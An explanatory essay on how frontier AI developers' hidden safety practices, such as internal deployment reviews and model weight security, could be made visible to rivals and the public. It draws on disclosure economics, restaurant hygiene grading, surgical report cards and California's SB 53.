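# Making Hidden AI Safety Practices Visible to Rivals and the Public

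## Which safety practices outsiders can see

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their measures against severe harm include testing models for dangerous abilities, guarding them against theft, and deciding who may use them inside and outside the company. Some of these practices are visible, meaning that rivals and the public can observe them well enough to compare companies. Others are hidden, known only to the company or to people who must keep them confidential. Outsiders can reward or punish companies only for the practices they can see.

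Definitions of frontier AI differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses capability, and includes any general-purpose system that performs no more than a year behind the best. SB 53, the transparency law for frontier AI that California enacted in 2025, uses computing power. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Computing power is easier to measure than capability but tracks danger less closely.

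These companies publish most of their safety information in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework describes how a developer assesses and manages severe risks across all its models, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, or a model escaping human control. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted 12 companies with a published framework in May 2025. Under SB 53, the larger developers must publish one, called a "frontier AI framework". A system card describes a single model's capabilities, testing and safeguards; Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is an example. SB 53 also requires a "transparency report" with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and a developer may include that report in its system card.

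Competitive pressure here means pressure on a company to adopt a safety practice because rivals, customers, investors, staff or the public would notice its absence. It can counter the more familiar competitive pressure to ship faster. In April 2025, for instance, the news site TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had released its model GPT-4.1 without a safety report, an episode that Brundage and colleagues cite. The reporter needed no inside access to spot this, because the model was public and no report had been published with it. Rivals have their own reason to look, because some developers, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have already deployed, as Homewood and colleagues point out.

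### From published documents to internal controls

The table lists practices from most to least visible. Internal deployment means a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models it has not released publicly. Agents are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

| Practice | Visibility | What an outsider can observe today |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Visible | The text, its date, and changes between versions |
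| Releasing a system card | Visible | Whether it came out with the model, and what it covers |
| Running a bug bounty (payment for reported flaws) | Visible | The scope, rules and advertised rewards |
| Safeguards on a public model | Mostly visible | How the model answers harmful requests, but not the monitoring behind it |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Partly visible | The results the company reports, often without full methods |
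| Testing by outside evaluators | Partly visible | Sometimes a name and a finding, rarely the terms of the contract |
| Authority to stop a release | Mostly hidden | The names of committees, but not how often executives overrule them |
| Handling of staff concerns | Mostly hidden | The whistleblowing policy, if published, but not what became of those who used it |
| Security of model weights | Mostly hidden | Certificates and general descriptions |
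| Review before internal deployment | Mostly hidden | The company's own account, often after the fact |
| Monitoring of internal agents | Mostly hidden | The company's own account |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the nonprofit had seven experts grade nine AI companies, shows how much an outsider can do with the top rows. The graders could tell that Meta's bug bounties cover catastrophic risks, and that Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had yet to publish a full safety framework. They could also see that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. The press reported this too, for example in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Visibility didn't stop the four companies from retreating, but it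 let outsiders see them do it, whereas a company can drop a hidden practice without outsiders noticing.

Even for the top row, outsiders can see the document but not whether staff follow it. Homewood and colleagues note that this often remains unclear to nearly everyone outside the group that carries out the framework, including customers, governments, board members, senior managers and employees on other teams. Following a safety framework therefore belongs mostly among the hidden practices, even though having one is visible.

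Outsiders see only selected information about the practices in the middle of the table. System cards report test results, but Brundage and colleagues found that they vary a great deal in how they describe outside testing: some mention evaluators only in general terms, some leave out the methods, and some don't name the evaluators. This makes it hard for readers to tell a thorough outside test from a brief one.

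Outsiders have weaker, indirect evidence of how well a company protects its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Homewood and colleagues mention that Anthropic holds a certificate for ISO 27001, a general standard for information security, and that OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls. Such a certificate is evidence that someone checked how the company manages security, but not that a well-resourced thief would fail to get the weights.

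Outsiders learn about reviews done before internal deployment mainly when a company chooses to describe them. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, points to what it calls an overlooked detail in Anthropic's documents. The company had introduced a 24-hour review, focused on whether the model behaves as intended, before letting staff use it more widely as an agent. Anthropic dates the model's first internal release to February 24, 2026, after a successful alignment review, and the system card to April 7, so someone relying on the card learned of that review six weeks after it took place. SB 53, in AGORA's copy, requires large developers to send confidential summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services.

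Monitoring is no easier to check from outside. On April 10, three days after publishing a risk report on the same model, Anthropic (2026) issued a correction explaining that its testers had mounted trial attacks on one key component of a monitoring system, not on the full system. The company deserves credit for putting the correction in a public changelog, but it's hard to see how a reader could have found the error without Anthropic's help.

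A written policy on staff concerns can mislead outsiders. The Future of Life Institute reports that the experts behind the 2026 index thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but judged that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute sends companies a questionnaire to fill gaps like these. The one for its *AI Safety Index* (2025) had 16 questions on whistleblowing policies and three on internal deployments. The answers add information, but they are still the companies' own claims.

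Some of this secrecy is justified. A detailed public account of how a company protects its weights would help a thief, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless lists safety and security practices among the areas where the public knows too little. These positions are compatible because outsiders may need to know whether a control works but not how it works.

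### Why a hidden practice earns little

Economists use the term "credence goods" for goods whose quality the buyer can't judge even after paying. Darby and Karni (1973) added this category, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, to a classification that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, trace to Phillip Nelson's work of 1970. The earlier categories were search goods, such as clothing, which a buyer can judge by inspecting them before the purchase, and experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can judge by consuming them. The standard example of a credence good is car repair, because the owner can see that the car runs again but can't tell whether the mechanic replaced a part that was fine or charged for one he never fitted. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that this worry remains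 after the repair and the bill.

An AI model is several of these goods at once. A customer can look up its price and can learn whether it writes decent code by using it. Whether the developer reviewed the model before its own staff used it is a credence quality, because the product works the same either way. Similarly, the "dolphin-safe" label on a tin of tuna describes how the fish was caught, which a customer can't taste.

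When outsiders are unlikely to detect a false claim, a developer can gain more by claiming to follow a safety practice than by following it. Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewing models before internal use costs a developer $2 million a year in staff time and delay, and that customers who believe in the reviews bring in $5 million of extra profit. A developer that does the reviews and advertises them gains $3 million. If a false claim has a 5% chance of being exposed and exposure would cost $10 million, the expected loss is $0.5 million, so a developer that advertises the reviews without doing them can expect to gain $4.5 million.

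A developer does better to carry out a safety practice than to claim it falsely when p × L > c, where p is the chance of exposure, L is the loss if exposed, and c is the cost of the practice. In the example, p would have to exceed 20%. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a system card, so p is close to 100% and a false claim is hardly worth making.

The $5 million return can also shrink. Customers who realise that the claim costs little to make will trust it less, whoever makes it, and the careful developer then pays the full cost for a smaller return. Brundage and colleagues describe this as adverse selection, in which less cautious developers can make claims similar to those of responsible ones while spending less on safety.

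A developer will spend something on security even if nobody is watching, because its weights are among its most valuable property. But it lacks a commercial reason to spend more to protect everyone else from what a thief might do with the model. Accidents also sometimes expose hidden practices. A theft that becomes public is strong evidence of weak security, but a year without a reported theft is only weak evidence that security is good, because the company may have been lucky or may not have noticed a theft.

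Customers also have less reason to pay for AI safety than for good car repair. A car owner suffers from a bad repair and would gladly pay to know about it. Most of the harm from a stolen or uncontrolled model would fall on people who never bought anything from the developer, so customers might not pay extra for a safety practice even if they could see it perfectly. Showing hidden practices only to customers probably isn't enough, which is why the public, staff, investors and rivals matter as audiences too.

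### One claim, four kinds of evidence

Outsiders can get four forms of evidence about a hidden practice, which differ in how much the company controls what they learn. A developer might claim, for example, that "every model is reviewed before staff may use it".

Disclosure means that the company publishes the claim, perhaps as a line in its safety framework. Readers then know what the company wants them to believe, but a rival can easily copy the line. Readers also don't know whether "every model" includes a half-trained version or a reviewed model after another week of training, whether the team that built the model counts as staff, or whether a reviewer has the power to refuse. A compliance report is a disclosure in which the company says whether it kept the promises in its framework. This is an improvement because the report can make statements specific enough to be false. It might state,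 for example, that the company reviewed eleven models last year and gave staff early access to none.

An attestation is a signed statement by a named party that a specific claim is true. For example, a developer's head of security might attest that, between January 1 and June 30, no employee outside the training team had access to a model before its review ended. The signer is then personally accountable for the claim. An attestation makes the evidence more independent only if an outsider signs it, and it adds little if that outsider relies on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification under commercial pressure.

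In a compliance review, an outside party examines whether the company follows its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues list the sources a reviewer could use, and most apply directly to the example. An organisation chart identifies who is responsible for reviews, internal reports document each one, and engineers can tell an interviewer whether they ever used a model early. Technical records allow the strictest check. The reviewer compares the date each model first answered a request from staff with the date someone approved its review, and the claim is false if even one model was used before that approval.

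Homewood and colleagues leave the quality of a company's reviews to a separate "adequacy review", so the compliance reviewer doesn't assess it. If the framework promises a review, the company complies even if that review is a ten-minute checklist. The public may not learn much from the compliance review either, since in the most minimal version they propose, the company only acknowledges that it took place.

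In an audit, an independent party uses non-public information to check a company's claims and practices against stated criteria. A compliance review is a narrow audit that takes its criteria from the company's own framework. In a broader audit, auditors can also apply outside standards. They can then check whether each model's reviewers were independent of the people who wanted to use it, and whether the reviewers' tests could have caught a dangerous model.

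The auditor would also have to check that the list of models is complete, because comparing dates works only if the company has disclosed every model it has. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the task of confirming that nothing material is missing. The assurance level, a grade for how much confidence the conclusion deserves, reflects how much the auditor verified and how much they took on trust. By the same researchers' account, frontier AI auditing in the full sense they propose did not yet exist as of December 2025. Most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. They concentrated on models and seldom examined how the companies run themselves, which includes rules about when staff may use a new model.

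## When publishing a practice makes companies compete on it

Even if audits could settle any claim a developer makes about its safety practices, developers would still choose whether to publish the results, and those with poor results would prefer not to. In 1981 two economists argued that nearly all companies in this position would publish anyway, because outsiders would treat silence as bad news. If this argument, known as "unraveling", applies to AI, a ban on lying is enough to expose hidden practices and make companies compete on them. But the argument depends on several conditions, which AI safety practices meet unevenly.

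### Why silence counts against a company

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with a closed box of apples. Buyers can tell from its size that it holds between 0 and 100. The seller knows the number and can state it, say something vague or say nothing, but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Likewise, a buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and states the true number.

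The argument holds even when a seller has no rivals. With many sellers, the good ones will fairly obviously disclose their quality to avoid being mistaken for bad ones, but Grossman shows that a monopolist facing rational buyers will disclose its quality too. In his model, if the law already forbids lying, also requiring sellers to disclose facts that cost nothing to reveal has no further effect. He was arguing against the view that such a requirement is necessary.

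Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer's best response is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that any missing item is as unfavourable as it could be, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. Milgrom notes that the buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is the same completeness problem that arises with an AI developer.

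### The argument in numbers

Suppose each company's safety practice has a quality q, spread evenly from 0 to 100 across companies. The audience rewards each company, through sales, hiring or goodwill, according to the quality it believes the company has. Publishing a verified score costs the company c, in the same units.

When c = 0 and every company is silent, the audience credits each one with the average, 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. The companies still silent then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This lowers the silent companies' average to 12.5, and the process continues until only a company at zero has nothing to gain.

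When publishing has a cost, the process stops earlier. If all companies below a threshold t stay silent, they average t/2, and the audience credits each of them with that much. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If publishing costs 10, companies below 20 stay silent. A company at 15 would net 5 by publishing but gets 10, the average of the silent group, by staying silent.

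Now suppose half the audience draws no inference from silence and simply assumes the overall average of 50. The other half still reasons correctly. Silence is then worth ½ × t/2 + ½ × 50, or t/4 + 25, and the threshold company satisfies:

t − 10 = t/4 + 25, so ¾t = 35 and t ≈ 46.7

Nearly half of all companies now stay silent. They average about 23, but the audience as a whole credits them with about 37. More generally, if a share s of the audience assumes 50, then t = 2(c + 50s)/(1 + s), which gives these thresholds:

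| Share of the audience that assumes 50 | Publishing is free | Publishing costs 10 | Publishing costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| A quarter | 20 | 36 | 52 |
| Half | 33 | 47 | 60 |
| All | 50 | 60 | 70 |

The first column shows that even if publishing is free, a third of companies stay silent when half the audience gives them the benefit of the doubt. Lowering the cost of publication may therefore not be enough to fix the problem.

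People who ignore published scores altogether do less damage than people who trust silent companies, because they shrink the reward for publishing without rewarding silence. If half the audience assumes a score of 50 whatever a company does, publishing earns q/2 + 25 − c and silence earns t/4 + 25, so the threshold is t = 4c. That threshold is 40 when publishing costs 10, and it still falls to zero when publishing is free.

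The threshold also determines which companies have a reason to improve. A company that publishes gains a point for every point it improves. When the threshold is 20, a silent company that improves from 5 to 15 gains nothing, because the audience can't see the change and still credits it with 10. If it improves to 30 and publishes, it nets 20, so it gains 10 points for 25 points of improvement. Voluntary publication therefore gives the weakest incentive to the companies with the worst practices. This is the best reason for a mandate, since a company that has to publish gains from every point of improvement.

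All of this assumes that the audience rewards better quality at every level. Some developers tie their own standards to what competitors have already deployed, so a published score could lead them to lower those standards. A company that scores 80 and learns that its rivals all score 50 may decide it has been spending too much.

### How AI safety practices fare

One of the main theoretical questions in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a research review by Dranove and Jin (2010), is why sellers fail to disclose as the unraveling argument predicts. The usual answer is that one of the argument's conditions is missing. Outsiders must be able to verify the claims, publishing must cost little, the audience must pay attention, and everyone must agree on what counts as better.

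Grossman gives the example of a doctor who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" has no precise meaning. "Industry-leading security" has the same problem. A claim to have released a system card is precise and easy to check. A claim about internal deployment can be just as precise, but only someone with access to the company's records could check it.

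Grossman suggests that sellers can offer a warranty when a quality is too costly to verify. A carmaker can't easily prove that its cars are well built, but it can offer a warranty against breakdowns, which are easy to observe and more common in bad cars. The equivalent for model weight security would be a warranty against theft, but it would work poorly because thefts can go unnoticed and most victims would have no contract with the developer.

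The cost of publishing also varies by practice. Posting a safety framework costs little once the company has written it. Publishing a verified account of weight security requires paying an auditor and taking up engineers' time, and it may give thieves useful details. In the example above, every point of cost raises the threshold by two points, even when the whole audience reasons correctly. A method that proved a control worked without revealing how would lower the cost and so lead more companies to publish.

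Restaurant customers have an obvious interest in hygiene, but the way hygiene information is presented still affects their choices. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with the review site Yelp and the City of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others, and that a prominent alert on the worst ones cut them by a further 9%. AI customers have less at stake in a developer's internal reviews, so they would probably give them even less attention.

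Outsiders also need a reason to expect publication before they can fault a company for not publishing. The missing report for GPT-4.1 was news because OpenAI and its rivals normally published one. Companies have no such custom for most hidden practices. Bommasani and colleagues hope that transparency will advance competition, but find that the industry has not settled on norms for transparency. If no company discloses how it monitors its internal agents, readers have little reason to single one out.

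Silence is harder still to interpret if a company might have nothing to report. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a theoretical paper, tests are sometimes inconclusive, and a seller with a bad result keeps quiet so that buyers will confuse him with sellers who have no result. The effect can be large. Suppose publishing is free and the whole audience reasons correctly, but half of all companies, chosen at random, have no result. The silent group then mixes these companies, which average 50, with those whose results fall below t. Setting t equal to the average of that group gives:

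t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, so t ≈ 41

A company with a result of 40 can therefore withhold it and pass for one that never ran the test. For AI developers, this matters most with dangerous-capability tests, because outsiders often can't tell whether a company ran a test and disliked the result or never ran it. Requiring companies to list every test they had run, even without the results, would make this much harder to hide.

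Readers' limited time creates a similar problem. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few facts, and finds that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If readers can absorb only three test results, a company with 20 scores spread evenly between 0 and 100 can show them three between about 86 and 95. A sceptical reader will assume that the other 17 are no better than the worst one shown, but they could be anywhere below that. A longer report doesn't help such a reader much, which is one argument for a standard format that fixes which facts come first.

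The hardest condition to meet may be a single agreed scale. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have several attributes and buyers weigh them differently, a firm may choose not to disclose its quality, whether high or low, even if disclosure is free. In a 2005 article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, the economist Phillip Leslie said that a single grade for health insurers would mean little because one customer wants low cost and another wants the best care. He added that insurers might try to meet the grade's criteria even where these were the wrong ones. AI buyers also differ. A hospital may care most about what happens to its data, while a security researcher wants a model that refuses fewer requests, and neither has much use for a score that combines both with how well the company protects its model weights.

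Good companies sometimes stay silent too. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of voluntary restaurant grading, found that the better A-grade restaurants tended not to show their grades, while the weaker As and the stronger Bs did. The paper's preferred explanation is "countersignaling", in which a restaurant with a good reputation withholds its grade to show that it doesn't need the certificate. Customers who assumed that every hidden grade was bad would have misjudged some of the best restaurants.

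The unraveling argument therefore works fairly well for the existence of a safety framework or a system card, but poorly for weight security and internal deployment. Voluntary publication alone is unlikely to reveal much about those two, so it is useful to know what happened when governments required publication in other fields.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display a card with the result of their latest hygiene inspection, starting on January 16, 1998. The county had inspected restaurants at random times for years, so the cards gave customers information that officials already had. Inspectors start at 100 and deduct points for each violation, such as five for food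 at the wrong temperature and three for evidence of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earns an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C, while a restaurant below 70 displays its numerical score.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 of the county's restaurants from 1996 to 1998, using inspection records and quarterly revenue from tax data. Average scores rose from about 75 to about 90. They estimate that mandatory cards raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. The county also changed its scoring rules twice, which added about 8.1 and 2.3 points. Simply comparing the averages would therefore overstate the effect of the cards more than threefold.

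The cards also gave restaurants a financial reason to be clean. Before 1998, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Under mandatory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average one. It rose by about 0.7% at B-grade restaurants and fell by about 1% at C-grade ones.

Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule, and until then their restaurants received cards but could choose whether to show them. Scores there rose by 3.25 points, almost as much as under the mandate. This looks like unraveling, though Jin and Leslie caution that these restaurants may have been preparing for a mandate they expected. The revenue figures fit the theory less well. A-grade restaurants gained 3.3%, and B- and C-grade restaurants did not do measurably worse. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers took a missing card to mean the restaurant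 had not been inspected yet. If so, they gave restaurants that showed no card the benefit of the doubt, like the credulous half of the audience in the example.

Higher scores don't necessarily mean cleaner kitchens. After the cards were introduced, the distribution of scores spiked sharply at 90. Jin and Leslie think inspectors most likely overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. To test whether hygiene had improved, they looked at hospital admissions. Admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles in 1998, while they rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Their full model, which also used other digestive illnesses as a comparison, estimated that mandatory cards reduced admissions for food-related digestive illness by 20%.

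Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, report that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the study appeared, and that officials or commentators cited its illness finding in 61% of the debates they identified. But they argue that the finding is wrong. They extended the hospital data from five years to cover 1983 to 2009, and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law. The longer record shows that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently traceable largely to a single egg ranch, hit Southern California a few years before the grade cards were introduced. Much of the fall in 1998 was due to that outbreak subsiding. Reported salmonella fell by 41% that year in Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants, compared with 20%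 in Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, applying the original model to the other Southern California counties as if these had introduced the cards. None had changed its grading policy in those years, but the model still showed a reduction of roughly a quarter, about the same as it showed for Los Angeles in their data. The original model also assumed that food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they removed that assumption and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the effect disappeared.

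In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defend their original conclusion but concede some of the criticism. The decline in Los Angeles is pronounced compared with central and northern California, but statistically insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. The southern comparison seems more convincing because those counties went through the same outbreak. But it doesn't prove that the cards had no effect on health. In a working-paper version of the reanalysis, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that designs that avoid false positives lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects.

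Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and say they have no evidence against them. But Jin and Leslie relied heavily on the hospital data to show that restaurants had become cleaner and inspectors hadn't just become more lenient. Without that data, there is still strong evidence that customers responded to the grades, but weaker evidence that kitchens changed.

### Surgeons and factories

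In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. They adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, because surgeons who take the hardest cases lose more patients. But a formula can't account for everything a surgeon sees in a patient, so surgeons could improve their published rates, without operating any better, by turning away patients who were sicker than the formula showed.

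Suppose a hospital has 100 patients, and the formula assigns each a 3% risk of death. In reality, 90 of them face a 2% risk and ten frail ones face 12%, so the hospital should expect three deaths, just as the formula predicts. If it turns away the ten frail patients, it should expect 1.8 deaths among the remaining 90, while the formula predicts 2.7. Its adjusted death rate would fall by a third, even though its surgeons operate as before.

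Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this behaviour in national data on elderly patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme. They compared New York and Pennsylvania, which had report cards, with states that did not. They also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, because hospitals have much less control over who has a heart attack than over who gets surgery. They found that providers in New York and Pennsylvania shifted surgery towards healthier patients. The report cards also improved the match between patients and hospitals. On balance, though, spending rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients, at least in the short run. Ho and colleagues cite the study as evidence that disclosure can reduce social welfare.

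The Toxics Release Inventory raises a different problem, because the companies report on themselves. A 1986 law requires US industrial plants above a certain size to tell the Environmental Protection Agency each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the agency publishes the figures. Over roughly the first decade, reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by more than 40%. Supporters of disclosure often present this as a triumph, since the law set no limit on releases.

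Some of the reduction was probably real. But the law lets plants estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a plant can report less pollution just by changing how it estimates. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reported figures with readings from the agency's own air monitors. When companies reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar ones. The monitors also pick up pollution from other sources, so they can't show whether a particular plant's report is accurate, but the mismatch is good reason to doubt the reported total.

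### What separates better conduct from better numbers

A company under pressure to improve a published number will look for the easiest way to improve it. For a Los Angeles restaurant with a score of 80, that was probably cleaning the kitchen, because the restaurant couldn't choose the day of the inspection or write its own score. A hospital could improve its number by turning a patient away, which was easier than making its surgeons better, and a factory could improve its number by revising an estimate.

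Independent measurement therefore seems to matter more than publication alone. But it wasn't fully reliable even in Los Angeles, where inspectors bunched scores at 90 despite having no obvious stake in the result. A hard cut-off encourages such leniency and gives a restaurant at 91 no reason to aim for 99. Publishing the numerical score would have weakened both effects, though customers might have found it harder to use than a letter on the door.

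The surgeons' case suggests that the company must also not control which cases count. Deaths are about as hard to fake as any outcome, but the report cards still went wrong because hospitals could choose their patients. An AI developer has similar freedom when it decides which versions of a model count as new, or how hard to push a model in a test where a low score looks safe. A published figure on internal reviews would put pressure on companies' practices only if an outsider chose which models to check.

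The audience must also be able to act on what it learns. Diners could choose another restaurant, and the revenue figures suggest that some did. Pressure on AI companies to secure their model weights would have to come from large customers, insurers, investors, prospective staff and others who can withhold something the companies need.

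## What California's SB 53 makes public and what it leaves out

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. Developers write these documents themselves and decide most of what goes into them. Los Angeles, which made publication compulsory for restaurants, sent inspectors, but California does not. In the law's opening findings, legislators argue that transparency can advance competition and that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". SB 53 makes reporting mandatory but does much less to make it standardised or objective.

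### Who has to publish

The law applies to any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A common way to estimate a model's total is to multiply the number of its weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. If the developer then spends another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. Outsiders often can't do this calculation because many developers don't publish the figures.

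Most of the safety duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Google DeepMind's total therefore includes its parent company's revenue. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, an independent company that earns $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 becomes a large developer only in January 2028.

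Until then, its transparency reports need only give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of this reveals much about safety. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, suggests that every frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, but the statute requires this only of large ones.

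Published counts of frontier companies don't show which companies the law covers. Twelve companies had a safety framework in May 2025, and the Future of Life Institute graded nine in 2026, but neither count is based on computing power or revenue, which are the law's criteria. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis for legislators, lists DeepSeek's R1 as a frontier model alongside models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The analysis uses "frontier" to mean the most capable models in general, and doesn't estimate the computing power used to train any of them.

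The statute names no companies and creates no public register. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the most likely to meet both tests, but outsiders might have to take a borderline company's word on whether it does. Legislators seem to have seen this problem, because they required the California Department of Technology to consider how easily outsiders can verify which companies the definitions cover when it reviews those definitions. The department must recommend whether to change them by January 1, 2027, and every year after, but only the Legislature can make the change.

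### What the documents must contain

Both documents deal with "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
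- evaded the control of its developer or user

A developer can leave out the risk of a hundred separate cyberattacks that each cost $50 million, because no single attack is large enough to meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government.

A large developer's framework must describe how it "approaches" ten matters:

- building national, international and industry standards into the framework
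- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards based on those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it "extensively" inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
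- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, by outsiders or by staff
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

The developer must comply with what it publishes, but it can keep the description short. An earlier draft, reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 16 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), required developers to describe their practices "in specific detail", but the final bill omits those words. SB 53 standardises only the list of topics. The committee's September analysis states that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures, which is more accurate than the description "standardized safety frameworks" in Brookings' *What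 is California’s AI safety law*.

When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk from that model, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and what else the company did to follow its framework. A model counts as released only when the company makes it available to outsiders for use. Using it inside the company doesn't count, and neither does sharing it with a third party mainly for development or evaluation.

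Every large developer must also review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It doesn't have to announce the review, so if the framework stays the same, readers can't tell whether the developer reviewed it carefully or not at all.

If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law doesn't define "material" or set a standard for the justification. The delay could also let a developer act on a change before disclosing it. Suppose tests on March 1 show that a new model has crossed a threshold at which the framework requires stronger security. The developer could raise the threshold on March 3, release the model on March 10 and publish the change on April 2. A court might hold that the published version still applied in March, but the statute doesn't clearly rule this sequence out. The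 transparency report on March 10 would still have to summarise the test results, so an attentive reader could notice that the model had crossed the old threshold.

Despite this gap, the 30-day rule is one of the more useful parts of the law for competition. Several companies had already weakened their pledges to pause development, and outsiders noticed. A large developer that does this must now publish the new text and its reason for the change, which rivals and journalists can quote.

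### Comparing two frameworks

Two developers can comply with SB 53 and still publish frameworks that are hard to compare. The table shows what two hypothetical developers might write for four of the required items.

| Required item | Developer A | Developer B | What a reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Extra safeguards once a model gives a novice "meaningful" help with a biological weapon | Extra safeguards once a model scores above 70% on a named virology test | Both present but not comparable |
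| Third-party assessment | An outside laboratory tests every model for ten working days before release | No outside assessment at present | Comparable |
| Weight security | Controls follow a recognised standard for information security | Redacted, with a note that the details would help attackers | A present but not comparable, B empty |
| Internal use | Review before anyone outside the training team uses a model | Review before "extensive" internal use | Both present but not comparable |

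Only the second row allows a clear comparison, and B's answer there is useful because it is blunt. SB 53 probably permits that answer, since the committee reads the law as requiring developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage risks. In the last row, a reader can guess that B is less strict but can't tell whether "extensive" means 20 employees or 5,000.

Real companies' thresholds differ in much the same way. The July analysis quotes two 2025 examples from the California Report. Google's threshold for cyberattacks was a model whose help could cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI's "high" threshold for biology was a model that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and OpenAI wrote that its models were close to it.

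These thresholds cover different dangers, but they would be hard to compare even if both covered cyberattacks. Suppose a model cuts the cost of an attack by a skilled team from $1 million to $200,000. The cost has fallen only fivefold, so the model stays below a threshold like Google's. If the same model lets a novice carry out an attack that previously took an expert, it would cross a threshold like OpenAI's. One company could then report that its model had crossed its threshold while the other reported that an equally dangerous model had not.

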